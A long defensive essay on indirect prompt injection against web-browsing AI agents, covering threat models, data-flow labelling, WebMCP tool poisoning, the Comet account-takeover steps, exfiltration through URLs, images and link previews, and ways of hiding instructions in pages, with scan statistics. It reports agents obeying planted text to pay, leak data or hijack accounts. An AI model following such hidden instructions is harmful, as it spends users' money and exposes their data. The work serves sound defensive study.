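# Designing AI agents that read untrusted web pages: which steps belong in ordinary code and which in a language model

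## How an agent reads a web page, and why the page can give it orders

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as fetching a web page or sending a payment, and receives their results. Agents now shop, book flights and manage calendars for people, which requires them to read pages that strangers wrote. A stranger can put instructions in a page, and the agent may carry them out with the user's money and accounts. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. No training method found so far rules it out, so developers have to decide which parts of an agent's work a model may do and which belong in ordinary code, which follows fixed rules.

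Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular desk lamp from an online shop they have never used, for at most £60 including delivery. The agent searches for the lamp, fetches the shop's page and reads the price and the seller's name. It checks that the site is not known to be dangerous and that the company exists. Then it pays and emails the user a summary. The page also contains customer reviews, which anyone could have written, and a one-line message to AI assistants that the shop is verified and the spending limit is waived. This line is hidden from human visitors; there are many ways to hide text on a web page while leaving it in the file.

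### From the fetch to the next action

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines a language model as taking one sequence of tokens and producing another, where tokens are the basic units of text that a model processes, typically words or pieces of words. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) points out that a model can only produce text, and that the surrounding system carries out the actions.

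Tool calls connect the model to the agent's code. A tool is a function in that code, for example one that downloads a page or one that sends money. The developer gives the model a short structured description of each tool, giving its name, what it does, and which values it needs. To call a tool, the model outputs the tool's name with the values filled in, and the code runs the function. The code also holds the passwords and account details that the function needs.

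All the text a model can draw on at a given step sits in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to a working memory. The window has a fixed maximum size. It usually begins with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and it grows as the agent works. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the cycle that fills it, the agent loop. For the lamp it runs roughly like this:

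1. The code sends the model the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request.
2. The model outputs a call to the search tool, with the lamp's name as the value. The code runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back.
3. The model outputs a call to the fetch tool, with the shop's address. The code downloads the page, converts it to text and adds that too. The reviews and the hidden line come in along with the price.
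4. The model now produces its next output from everything in the window. That might be a call to look up the company, or it might be a call to pay.
5. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call.

The page can influence the agent's actions at step 4, because the next action depends on the request, the system prompt and the page together. The resulting tool call contains no record of which words led to it. If the code receives a well-formed call to pay £95, the call looks the same whether a mistake, a changed request or the hidden line caused it.

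Anthropic's web search and web fetch services run on its own servers, and the fetched text normally goes straight to the model. The developer's code receives a record of what ran and what came back only afterwards, so it cannot check the text before the model reads it.

### Instructions and page text share one sequence

Software for language models stores the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's replies and the tool results as separate entries, each labeled with a role. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library for running models, explains that the software flattens these entries into one token sequence, usually with special marker tokens where each speaker's turn begins. The model receives only this sequence and continues it. Two models built from the same base can use quite different markers. The markers are a convention the model learns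 in training, and how strongly they influence it depends on how well that training worked.

Developers train models to give a user's words more authority than a tool result. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models distinguish the two. They trained small classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role label enclosed a piece of text. They used identical web text under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label itself. Then they applied the classifiers to text written the way users write but labelled as tool output, as a command in a web page would be. In one model the classifier rated that text about 88% user and 9% tool, which shows that style had overridden the label. Greater confusion also predicted more successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private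 data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

A model can act on requests in text it was only supposed to summarise, even when nobody intends harm. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) gave a model in a simulated email program instructions to summarise some messages and never act on requests inside them. One message, a friendly note about a team-building event, asked its recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent one.

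The same researchers proposed a way to measure the problem. They take a task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and add a small unrelated question, such as what a group of crows is called. They run the model twice, once with the question among the instructions and once with it inside the text to be judged. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has probably answered the question. Let *N* be the number of cases in which the answer appears when the question is an instruction, and *M* the number of those in which it also appears when the question is only data. The separation score, 1 − *M*/*N*, is 1 for a model that never acts on its data and close to 0 for one that treats data and instructions alike. On 9,160 such cases, none of the models of that time scored high, and rewording the prompts or training the models further either helped little or made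 them less useful. Newer models do better, but improvement may not lead to a guarantee, for reasons that an older problem in computing illustrates.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. For years many websites built those commands by gluing a visitor's typing into a sentence of SQL, for example to look up an order:

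```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
```

A visitor who typed a quotation mark followed by a command of their own could close the intended value early, and the database would run the rest. Typing `'; DROP TABLE orders;` in the email box might delete every order in the shop. This is SQL injection. The cure is the parameterised query:

```
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", [email])
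```

Here the code fixes the structure of the command before the visitor's text goes in. The question mark holds a place for a value, and the database treats whatever text replaces it as a value, even if that text is valid SQL. The code doesn't need a list of suspicious phrases or a guess about the visitor's intentions. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write that "detection lost and structure won" in the history of several other well-known weaknesses where data turned into commands.

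When the programmer Simon Willison first wrote about the problem, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), he too wished for a model that would accept two separate inputs, one for instructions and one for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models currently work.

A parameterised query relies on a parser, software that applies the grammar of SQL to determine which words are commands. English has no grammar that does this, and a language model has no parsing step. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". The article warns security professionals that the comparison with SQL injection can mislead them into expecting a complete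 fix. The agent also has to use the page's text to decide what to do next, since it should buy the lamp at £58 but not at £80. A developer therefore cannot simply stop the text from affecting the agent's actions.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues at IBM, 2026) describes the closest thing yet to a parameterised prompt. It reserves six marker tokens that ordinary text cannot produce. Every instruction and every piece of data goes into its own named block, and a separate execution block points to the one instruction that the model should carry out. The team trained two small models on millions of examples in this format, many with decoy instructions that the execution block did not point to. On two standard sets of indirect attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from between 53% and 100% to between 0.02% and 5.6%. But when IBM's own security team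 generated new variations, about 15% of the indirect attacks still worked on the smaller model and about 20% on the larger.

The IBM design achieves half of the SQL fix. Attackers can't forge its markers, much as they can't forge the question mark in the query. But a database cannot treat a value as a command, whereas the model is only less likely to do so. The IBM researchers call the result "a learned behavior rather than an enforced guarantee."

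### Indirect prompt injection

The attack got its name in September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was instructed to translate a text into French. The text contained an order to disregard that instruction and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. Willison wrote about it the next day and proposed the term "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but did not know how to prevent prompt injection reliably.

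In those early cases the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that attackers with no access to the system can try to make an agent act for them by placing instructions in content it will later retrieve, such as a website, an email or a code library. They named this indirect prompt injection. One of their targets was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open in the browser. They found that text on the page affected the model even when the user could not see it.

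*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) confirmed more than 15,000 instances of such text on ordinary websites. A few resemble the lamp shop example. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. One site offered a software library and hid step-by-step directions for paying a "license fee", according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. Zscaler gave a test agent a browser and a payment tool and tried it with 26 different models, four of which paid. The sums were between one and five dollars, and Zscaler suspects that the attackers chose them to stay under agents' spending limits. A £60 cap on the lamp errand would not have blocked such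 a payment.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means talking people into things, more than blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions. The lamp shop's hidden line fits this description because it contains no command, only two false statements that would make an improper purchase look proper.

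### What to assume about the attacker

Security designers start with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. In the usual threat model for agents that read the web, the attacker writes some of the untrusted content but cannot change the agent's code or the model. Untrusted content is any text or image that someone other than the user or the developer could have created, whatever site it comes from. Narisetty and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the system works, including its defences, and can keep trying.

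The last and strongest part is the assumption that once a model has read the attacker's content, the attacker can dictate whatever that model outputs. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption and calls it deliberately strong. In the lamp example, this means that once the shop's page enters the context window, the attacker chooses the next tool call and every value in it. The attacker also writes the summary emailed to the user, and controls the answer if the agent asks the same model whether the shop seems honest.

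Nikolić and colleagues assume that a site's owner is honest and that the danger comes from other people's contributions, such as reviews. That is reasonable for a large, established site. It is not safe for the lamp errand, because the owner of an unfamiliar shop may well have written the hidden line. The price, the company name and the product description are therefore as suspect as the reviews.

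The assumption is too pessimistic about how models usually behave. Twenty-two of the 26 models Zscaler tested did not pay. When Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with instructions like those they had found on real pages, models complied in at most 8% of cases, and that rate was for smaller models given plain text. But these were mostly crude, recycled attacks that had not been tuned to a particular target, and tuned attacks can succeed far more often. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study of twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

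Repeated attempts also make a prompt injection more likely to succeed. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, Narisetty and colleagues cite an attack success rate in coding tasks of 4.7% for a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. Newer models may well resist more attempts. But a malicious page costs almost nothing to keep online, and every agent that visits gives the attacker another attempt. OpenAI, in a blog post that Fortune (2025) quoted, called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

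How often attacks succeed is one reason to assume that an attacker controls the model's output, but I think the decisive reason is what a developer can check. Nobody can list every phrasing that might sway a given model, so nobody can confirm that it will ignore the next hidden instruction. Under this assumption, the developer instead checks what the code would do with the worst possible tool call. They can find out by reading and testing the code, and the answer stays the same when they switch to a newer model.

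An agent built on this assumption will refuse or delay some harmless actions. That caution may not be worth it for an agent that only summarises news articles, but it is easier to justify for one that can spend money. If the £60 limit appears only in the prompt, the designer has to assume that the hidden line can cancel it. A payment function that checks each amount against the limit the user set will reject a £95 payment however many times the attacker requests it.

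## Mapping where untrusted text enters, travels and takes effect

A limit in the payment function stops the lamp shop from taking more than £60, but the hidden line could still make the agent send the user's home address to a stranger or save a false note that misleads it on next month's errand. A developer can find such routes before an attacker does by mapping the agent's data, recording where each piece comes from, who could have written it and what it can cause.

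### Drawing the map

Security engineers call this a data-flow diagram. It contains outside parties (the user, the shop, the search company), processes that transform data (the model and the agent's own code), stores that hold it (the context window, a file of saved notes) and arrows for the flows between them. The lamp agent might look like this:

```
user             --- request -->  +---------+
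user's profile   --- address -->  |         |
search company   === results ==>  | context |
lamp shop        === page =====>  | window  | --> model === tool call ==> agent's code
lookup services  === answers ==>  |         |                                  |
saved notes      === notes ====>  +---------+                                  v

payment, web request, email, saved notes
```

The double lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary around the software the developer runs. They trust the system prompt, the tools' code and the permission rules, but not web pages, emails or database records from outside, even when a legitimate tool delivers them.

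The double line separates the model from the agent's code, even though the developer chose both, because the model has just read untrusted text. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib advise browser makers to treat a model's output as potentially unsafe once the model has received page text along with the user's request.

The next step is to list the sources, where data enters, and the sinks, where it has an effect. OpenAI uses this kind of analysis for ChatGPT, reasoning that an attacker needs both a way to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe dangerous sinks as things that can change or disclose state. A payment changes state, and a web request discloses whatever it contains to the server that receives it. The fetch tool is therefore a sink as well as a source, although developers may think of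 it as read-only.

### Labels, and what happens to them inside a model

Each flow then gets a provenance label, which records where the data came from. Code keeps this label outside the model. The simplest label has two values, trusted and untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a more informative label, the set of everyone who could have written the data. A label can cover a whole tool result or a single field in it.

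Whether text can be trusted depends on who wrote it. On a large marketplace, one product page may contain a menu by the marketplace, a description by an independent seller, reviews by customers and advertisements by other companies. All of it arrives from the same domain over the same secure connection, so a developer who labels the domain as trusted also trusts every reviewer and advertiser. Nikolić and colleagues count content as untrusted if the page's owner cannot vouch for it, including listings the owner pulled in from elsewhere. On the lamp errand, nobody can vouch for the owner either, so the whole page is untrusted.

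Private data needs a second label, which lists who may read it. The label on the user's delivery address might list the user and the chosen shop, while the label on a letter from the user's doctor might list only the user.

Labels must also follow data through the model. Let W(*x*) be the set of possible writers of an item *x*, and R(*x*) the set of permitted readers. If a model reads items *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and produces *y*, then

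```
W(y) = W(x₁) ∪ W(x₂) ∪ … ∪ W(xₙ)      (anyone who could have written any input)
R(y) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)      (only those who may read every input)
```

If the model reads the user's request and a page with reviews, the user, the shop's owner and every reviewer are possible writers of its next tool call. If it reads the delivery address and the doctor's letter, only the user may read its output, even if that output is a single word. When the labels are only "trusted" and "untrusted", this becomes the propagation rule that whatever a model writes after reading untrusted content is itself untrusted.

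The rule covers summaries, translations, tool calls, the model's own notes and its reasoning, which is the text it produces for itself before it answers. Willison (2026) describes a paper in which an attacker gets one model to reason about sending data out and then feeds that reasoning to another model. Models seem much more likely to follow an instruction once it appears in their own reasoning.

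The rule is deliberately blunt because the code cannot reliably detect whether the model ignored the reviews. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too cautious, and point to a less restrictive method that works out which inputs influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those alone. The second answer needs only the labels of those inputs.

### The lamp purchase, flow by flow

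The table applies this to the whole errand. "All" in the last column means payments, web requests, the email to the user and the saved notes.

| Data and where it comes from | Who could have written it | Which model reads it | Sinks it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, typed by the user | The user | The agent's model | All |
| Delivery address, from the user's profile | The user | The agent's model | All |
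| Card details, from the code's own store | The user | None | Payment |
| Search results | The search company and every site listed | The agent's model | All |
| Price, seller's name, description and hidden line, from the shop's page | The shop's owner | The agent's model | All |
| Reviews, from the same page | Anyone | The agent's model | All |
| Advertisements, from the same page | Advertisers and the firms that place their advertisements | The agent's model | All |
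| Headers, redirects and error messages, from the shop's server | Whoever runs the server | The agent's model | All |
| Answer from the site-safety lookup | The lookup service | The agent's model | All |
| Answer from the company lookup | The register, and the company for details it filed itself | The agent's model | All |
| Notes from earlier errands | Anyone whose text the model had read when it wrote them | The agent's model | All |
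| Tool calls and the emailed summary, from the model | Everyone above whose text the model has read so far | The agent's model, at its next step | All |

The last column hardly varies, because one model reads almost everything and can call every tool. A sentence in a review can influence a call to the payment function as easily as the user's own request can. The model doesn't see the card details, because the code inserts them when it makes a payment. A web page therefore can't make the model reveal them, though it could still make the model pay the wrong shop.

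The site-safety lookup has a subtler weakness because the model chooses which address to look up after reading the shop's page. The service is trustworthy and the shop cannot change its results, but the hidden line may cause the model to look up a different, reputable site. The agent would then receive an accurate result for that site instead of the shop's.

Labels also depend on timing. When the model makes its first search, it has read only the request, the profile and the saved notes, so that search is trustworthy if the notes are clean. From the first search result onwards, every tool call is untrusted, even the one that buys the right lamp at £58. Microsoft has built the design of Costa and colleagues into its software for making agents, and lists as a current limitation that once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops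 that text. Because an agent that refused every untrusted action could never finish the errand, the developer has to change the map so that fewer rows end in "All".

### Entry points that are easy to miss

Untrusted text can enter through link previews as well as the body of a page. Many assistants automatically fetch the title and description of any link that comes up in a conversation. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, built an agent that does this and hid instructions in places such as page titles and description fields. Although the user asked only for a summary, the agent sent private data to the attacker's server in about 89% of 480 runs. Safety checks on the agent's answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The team used a small model and put the private data straight into its context window, so the success rate is weak evidence about stronger models, but the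 entry points are the same for any model.

The text in search snippets comes from the listed sites, even though the search company chooses which words to display. If the agent's code refuses to fetch a suspicious site only after the model has read that site's snippet, untrusted text has already reached the model.

A server can also answer a request with a redirect, which sends the agent to another address. Code that labels the page by the address it first requested then attributes it to the wrong author, so it should record every address in the chain. Response headers, the short fields that a server sends ahead of a page, may contain free text such as a file name, and error messages may contain free text too. If a fetch fails and the code passes the server's error message to the model, whoever runs the server can still get text to the model even though no page loaded.

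Narisetty and colleagues treat saved memory and the outputs of other agents as untrusted. Another agent's report is only as trustworthy as what that agent read. Memory is easy to mistake for trusted text because the file sits on the developer's own disk. Suppose the model reads the hidden line and saves a note that the lamp shop is verified and needs no spending limit. A month later, the user orders a chair from the same shop. The agent reads its own note before it fetches any pages, and nothing about the note suggests that it came from outside. Zhang and colleagues study a shorter delay, in which an instruction enters through an early read and takes effect several steps later, when the agent reaches an action that can change something.

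### Tools that a website supplies

So far the developer has written every tool description. WebMCP, a protocol Google is testing in Chrome, lets a website supply tools to agents that visit it. The lamp shop could provide an "add to basket" tool, so the agent wouldn't have to find and press the right button. The shop would write the tool's description, which would go to the model.

Chrome for Developers (2026) warns of two routes for an attack. The first is a malicious manifest, in which the site hides instructions in a tool's definition, where they can reach the model before it calls any tool. The second is contaminated output, in which a tool on an otherwise trustworthy site returns text from other people, such as user comments, that contains instructions. Huang (2025) had named the same two routes in slides for Microsoft, *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*.

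Tool definitions on a web page may not come from the site itself, because many pages load scripts from advertisers and other outside companies, and these scripts can register tools too. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on an otherwise trustworthy page where an attacker controlled one such script. When the script registered a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name before the site could register its own, all three models called it and leaked data in every run. Users might well notice this attack, since the agents completed only 17% of the original tasks. In a less noticeable version, the script added an extra tool and described it as a required step in the work. This leaked data in 59% of runs on average, but the agents completed 81% of the tasks, so most users would have seen their task finish normally.

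Several published defences would miss a malicious tool description. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted, and Zhang and colleagues exclude malicious ones from their threat model. Both assumptions are reasonable when the developer writes the tools. With WebMCP, however, the site and any of its scripts can write to the tool list, so the agent's map needs to include that list as another source of untrusted text.

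WebMCP also lets sites attach hints to their tools. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises site owners to use one hint for tools that return user-generated or outside data, and another for tools that only read. The site writes these hints itself, just as it writes the tool descriptions. Marking reviews as untrusted gives the agent useful information, but a dishonest shop can leave the mark off. The read-only hint is riskier because it makes a tool look safer. Chrome advises agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or this hint clearly indicates otherwise. Lee and colleagues found that malicious tools with the read-only hint set, and no other persuasion, had an average success rate of 87%, against 0% for the same kind of tool with neutral settings. A sensible rule is to let a site's hints lower the agent's trust in a tool but never raise it.

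### Ways out

Some sinks, such as sending an email, are obvious, but others look like reading or displaying. A URL can carry data because anyone can append text to it and the server that receives the request records the whole URL. If the hidden line gets the agent to fetch a URL with the user's home address added to the end, the attacker only has to read the server's log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites does not fully prevent this, because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere and a request can begin at a trusted domain and end at the attacker's. Searching each request for secrets can also miss leaks. Lan and colleagues split the stolen data across several requests and cut the amount visible in any single one by 73%.

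Images leak data in the same way, because displaying one means requesting it from a server. Willison (2023) describes how an injected instruction could make ChatGPT link to an image on any server and encode private data in the image's address. The chat window then loaded the image without a click. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* dates the first report of this to early 2023. Bing Chat had the same flaw, which Microsoft fixed that May by generally preventing images from loading.

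Messaging apps can leak data in a way that the agent's developer may not control. When a link appears in a chat, apps such as Slack and Telegram often fetch the linked page to display a preview. If an agent replies with a link that contains private data, the app sends that data to the linked site as soon as the message arrives. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was vulnerable to this in its default Telegram setup. Changing one line in a settings file fixes the problem there, but someone has to know that link previews can leak data.

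Text shown to the user is also a sink. The emailed summary of the lamp purchase might contain a link for the user to click, or a claim that the payment failed and that they should send the money by bank transfer. Narisetty and colleagues point out that defences which check an agent's actions don't prevent this, because the user takes the harmful step after reading the text.

Labels on data also don't prevent a small leak through the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues note that someone who can watch which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may learn something from those choices alone. If the agent fetches one page for homeowners and another for renters, whoever runs the server can tell which group the user belongs to, even though neither request contains private data.

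### When the label is wrong

Code can apply the propagation rule perfectly and still allow an attack if the first label is wrong. Narisetty and colleagues consider assigning that label the part that published systems specify least, and they expect real deployments to fail there.

Text that the user pastes is one hard case. Suppose the user copies the shop's delivery terms into the chat and asks whether they are fair. Most designs trust user messages, but the shop wrote these terms, and they may contain something the user did not notice. A chat window can usually detect a paste, so designers can label pasted text separately and keep the trusted label for what the user typed. This will wrongly mark people's own notes as untrusted when they paste them, but that is a smaller error than treating a stranger's text as the user's instructions.

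A trusted page is harder to label when it quotes someone else. For example, the lamp's manufacturer, whose site the developer trusts, might print praise from customers. The manufacturer can vouch for the quotations if an employee chose them and typed them in, but not if the site pulls in the latest comments automatically. The page may look the same either way, so it is safer to label each quotation as coming from the person quoted.

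Software can help draw these lines within a page, but not perfectly. Nikolić and colleagues gave a model the structure of real pages with all the text removed, so that it could not follow instructions in the text, and asked which regions were likely to hold outsiders' content. Judged against hand-made labels, the model missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and between 10% and 11% on GitLab, a code-sharing site.

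Developers also forget to label tools. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the company's label-tracking system in May, stated that the system would treat the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer had forgotten to label a fetch tool, the system would have treated any page that tool fetched as trusted. According to Microsoft's later documentation, the output of an unlabelled tool now counts as untrusted but still as public. If that tool reads private files, their contents can leave through a tool that accepts only public data. An individual piece of content without a label, as opposed to a tool's output, still counts as both trusted and public.

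The cautious defaults for unlabeled text would be to treat its author as untrusted and its contents as private. This is annoying, because a few missing labels will make an agent refuse a lot of harmless work. But a refusal prompts somebody to add the label, whereas a permissive default can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

### Checking the map for dangerous combinations

Even a small agent has dozens of flows, most of them harmless. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a quick way to find the ones that let an attacker steal data. An agent is at risk if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In Willison's example, a single connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had all three. It could read the user's private projects, read public bug reports that anyone can file, and publish proposed changes.

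An agent fails the test if its map shows a context window that can hold both private data and untrusted text, attached to a model that can reach an outgoing sink. The lamp agent fails because its window holds the delivery address and the shop's page, and its fetch tool can send a request to any server.

Removing any one of the three parts is enough to prevent the theft. Willison (2026) argues that the way out is by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. He welcomes Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests by fixed rules, without using a model to decide. For the lamp purchase, removing the private data may be easier still. The agent needs the open web to find a shop, but the model doesn't need to know where the user lives. The code can fill in the address at checkout, as it already does with the card details. Any personal information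 in the saved notes would also have to be kept from the model.

The lamp agent could then pass Willison's test and still pay £58 to a fraudulent shop, because the test covers only data theft. Costa and colleagues therefore use two rules. The first allows data to leave only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it. The second allows a consequential action only if nobody untrusted could have influenced it. The second rule blocks the lamp purchase, since the price has to come from the shop's page. A developer who wants the agent to buy anything must decide which payment details the page may supply, such as an amount up to £60, and have code set the rest.

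### The Comet demonstration as a set of flows

In July 2025 Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the browser maker Brave, found a way to take over a user's account through Comet, a rival browser from the company Perplexity with a built-in agent. The user did nothing more than open a Reddit discussion and click a button to summarise the page. On a map, the attack has five flows:

1. A stranger's comment, hidden behind a spoiler tag, enters the model's context with the rest of the page. Anyone with a Reddit account could have written it, so everything the model produces from here on is untrusted.
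2. The model directs the browser to the user's Perplexity account page. The user's email address enters the context, which now holds private data.
3. The model starts a new login, using a variant of Perplexity's address with an extra dot at the end. The browser treats this as a different site where the user is not signed in, so Perplexity emails the user a one-time code.
4. The model opens Gmail, where the user is already signed in, and reads the code.
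5. The model posts the email address and the code as a reply to the original comment. The attacker reads the reply and can take over the account.

All three parts of the trifecta are present by step 2, and a developer could have seen that from the map without knowing what the comment contained. The browser protection that stops one site's scripts from reading another site's pages did not help, because the agent acted with the user's own access to every site. Chrome's guidance for agents recommends restricting an agent to the sites that its task requires. Here that would have blocked steps 2 to 4, since summarizing a Reddit page requires neither Perplexity's account page nor Gmail. It would not have blocked the reply in step 5, which went to Reddit, the same domain the attack came from.

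Perplexity made a first fix two days after the report, but Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. A test in mid-August suggested that the vulnerability was fixed, but after publishing the details on August 20, Brave found that attacks of this kind could still work. Sahib's later *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* describes several further disclosures and concludes that the whole industry is exposed.

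Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs the power to open a user's email and send messages when summarising a discussion. If the model behind the summary button could not navigate, read email or post, steps 2 to 5 would be impossible, and the stranger's comment could affect only the wording of the summary.

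## Text that people cannot see but the model can

The Reddit comment that took over Comet was behind a spoiler tag, so a reader could have clicked to see it. The lamp shop's hidden line appears nowhere on the screen, and whether the model receives it depends on the format in which the agent's code sends the page.

### From the server's response to the screen

Browsers and web servers communicate over HTTP. The server answers each request with a status code, headers, and then a body, which for a web page is HTML. Most headers have a fixed technical purpose, such as stating the body's file type, but a site's owner can also add headers with invented names and any text, which browsers ignore. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* gives `X-AI` and `X-Agent-Directive` as examples.

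The browser turns the HTML into the Document Object Model, or DOM, a tree of the page's elements. It then applies the page's style rules, written in a language called CSS, to work out each element's size, colour and position, and paints the result. An agent can take the page at any of these stages, which gives five common page representations:

- the raw response, with headers and body
- the HTML alone
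- stripped text, which is what remains after code removes the HTML tags
- an accessibility snapshot, an outline of the page's text, links and buttons that comes from the information browsers prepare for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people
- a screenshot

In the harmless example below, the first line is a header and the rest is the body. Each line gives the lamp a different colour.

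```
X-AI: The lamp also comes in grey.

<!-- The lamp also comes in green. -->
<script type="application/ld+json">
  {"@type": "Product", "description": "The lamp also comes in blue."}
</script>
<p>Desk lamp in black, £58 including delivery.</p>
<div style="display:none">The lamp also comes in red.</div>
<p style="color:white; background:white">The lamp also comes in yellow.</p>
<img src="lamp.jpg" alt="The lamp also comes in orange.">
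```

The green line is a comment, which browsers never display. The blue one is in JSON-LD, a block of machine-readable facts that sites include mainly for search engines. The orange one is alt text, which describes a picture to people who can't see it. A human visitor sees only the black lamp, its price and the photograph.

| Line | Raw response | HTML | Stripped text | Snapshot | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
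| Grey (header) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Green (comment) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Blue (JSON-LD) | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No | No |
| Black (ordinary text) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red (`display:none`) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yellow (white on white) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Orange (alt text) | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Only if the picture fails to load |

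Removing the tags leaves the red and yellow lines in the text and deletes the markup that showed they were hidden. The snapshot leaves out the red line because screen readers skip it, but keeps the yellow one because screen readers ignore colour. The screenshot fully hides letters only if they match the background exactly. If they are a shade off, the difference is still in the pixels, and a model may be able to read text that a person can't see.

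The "usually" entries depend on the software. Tools that convert pages to Markdown, a simple text format, often keep alt text, and some extractors read JSON-LD to find a title or a price. A developer can publish a page like this one and print what their fetch tool passes to the model.

A model given the raw response may also confuse a page's text with protocol instructions. A browser follows a redirect only if it arrives in the proper part of the response. If the words "307 Temporary Redirect" appear in a blog post, the browser just displays them. Kaplan (2026) warns in *Semantic Protocol Confusion* that a language model reads for meaning instead of following such parsing rules, which can cause odd failures when developers give it a browsing tool.

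### What the scans have found

Khodayari and colleagues searched for hidden instructions in about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They checked 1.2 billion URLs for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and added matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Many of the 31,206 matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers therefore grouped similar matches and checked them by hand, except for those in headers, which they accepted automatically because such phrases have no normal use there. This left 15,387 injections:

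| Where the text was | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| HTML elements such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data such as JSON-LD | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% |

Browsers render only the HTML elements in this table, so about 70% of the injections were in places that no visitor would see. To find out how many of the other 4,608 were visible, the team loaded their pages in a real browser in January 2026. By then 1,583 had disappeared, and another 86 were on pages that failed to load. Of the 2,939 that remained, 2,703 were invisible, which brings the invisible share of the whole collection to about 87%.

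The team also recorded how each page hid its text:

| Method | Test | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| Letters close to the background colour | Contrast ratio below 4.5 | 2,397 |
| Another element on top | The browser reports a different element at that point | 1,860 |
| Outside the visible part of the window | Position compared with the window | 1,802 |
| Tiny letters | Font size of 1 pixel or less | 1,358 |
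| Tiny element | Width or height of 1 pixel or less | 851 |
| Switched off | `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` | 281 |
| Cropped away | Clipping properties | 108 |
| Behind the page's other layers | Negative stacking order | 29 |
| Transparent | Opacity of 0 | 20 |
| Pushed far off the page | Large negative offset | 20 |

The counts add up to more than three times the number of hidden injections because pages often combine methods. A filter that checked only for switched-off elements would miss about nine in ten hidden injections. Some of the larger counts may be too high. The contrast threshold of 4.5 comes from accessibility guidelines for comfortable reading, and plenty of pale grey small print falls below it. The window test may also count text that a visitor could reach by scrolling.

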